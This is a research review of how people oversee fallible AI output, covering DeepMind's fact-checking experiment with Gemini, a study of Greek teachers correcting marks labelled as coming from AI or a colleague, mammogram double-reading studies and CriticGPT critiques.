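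*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI assistant's help are useful when the assistant may be wrong. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The assistant searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

The main comparison used 280 difficult sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of them, so it could easily mislead people. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of its output. The table shows individual accuracy where Jain and colleagues report it, and otherwise how each group compared with people who had no help.

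| Help shown | When the AI verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Significantly worse |
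| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only help the researchers judged both useful when the AI was right and harmless when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong that they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Quoted evidence lets people judge for themselves instead of relying on a verdict.

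However, the assistant can reach a wrong verdict from accurate evidence, for example by finding the right web page and misreading it. Showing people only the page would then help them because it leaves out the mistake. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do with misleading evidence.

The opposing arguments were like a short debate, with one version of the assistant arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They neither misled people nor helped them. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored both.

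People who saw the assistant's confidence scores still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though its confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. The scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with higher scores were more often right. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, although they also gave AI predictions too little weight.

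Telling people the system's overall accuracy may not help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people searching mammograms made worse decisions when they had this information. The images resembled those in Kunar's earlier experiments, with a cancer in 12 of 200. Someone who learns that a detector is highly accurate has little reason to search an unmarked image, and the overall figure doesn't show which images the detector got wrong.

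A general warning may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received such a warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who received none. These figures are self-reported, and someone can notice one error while missing many others.

The value of help also changes with practice. When Google DeepMind repeated its experiment with the same pool of workers, their accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores significantly reduced it. A display that helps new staff in testing could therefore hinder them a few months later.

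AI-written critiques describe what is wrong with an answer. Jain and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues' 2024 work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes such critiques. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. This result combines correct and mistaken critiques, so it doesn't show whether mistaken ones still help. An AI critic that lists more real faults also tends to list more invented ones. Reviewers can often check an invented fault because the critique describes it, but they can't tell from the critique which faults it leaves out, and a long list of other faults could make them think the search was complete.

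### The AI label

Even a label naming the source can change how people treat an error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system, and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the strict version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The teachers then gave their own mark.

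| | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague | Average distance from the fair mark, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too strict | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too strict, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they believed the mark came from AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error left uncorrected under the colleague label. Without this adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label's effect was modest on both estimates, and teachers corrected only about half of the three-point error even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's.

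For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, however, so it does not exclude an effect as large as the one for strict marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the effects on strict and lenient marks did differ significantly when they analysed all the teachers together.

The checklist makes the result more worrying in one way, because teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. They had enough evidence and only needed to be more willing to overrule the AI's mark. But ordinary grading rarely has an explicit checklist, and doubt about the right mark might make teachers rely more on AI or trust their own judgement instead.

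Rigissa Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark, so their decision could have influenced the rating. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when the mark was strict, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

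The tendency to leave the AI's strict marks in place was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they do not support the idea that familiarity with technology makes someone a better overseer.

Experts do not always defer more to AI than to people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers of mammograms who received a first opinion from either a radiologist or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

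The AI system's errors may have been easier to correct than the radiologists', since overruling a false alarm might be easier than finding a missed cancer. The second readers may also have been more sceptical of AI than the Greek teachers were. An organisation could test how its own reviewers respond to the label by giving them the same planted errors, randomly labelled as the work of AI or of a colleague.
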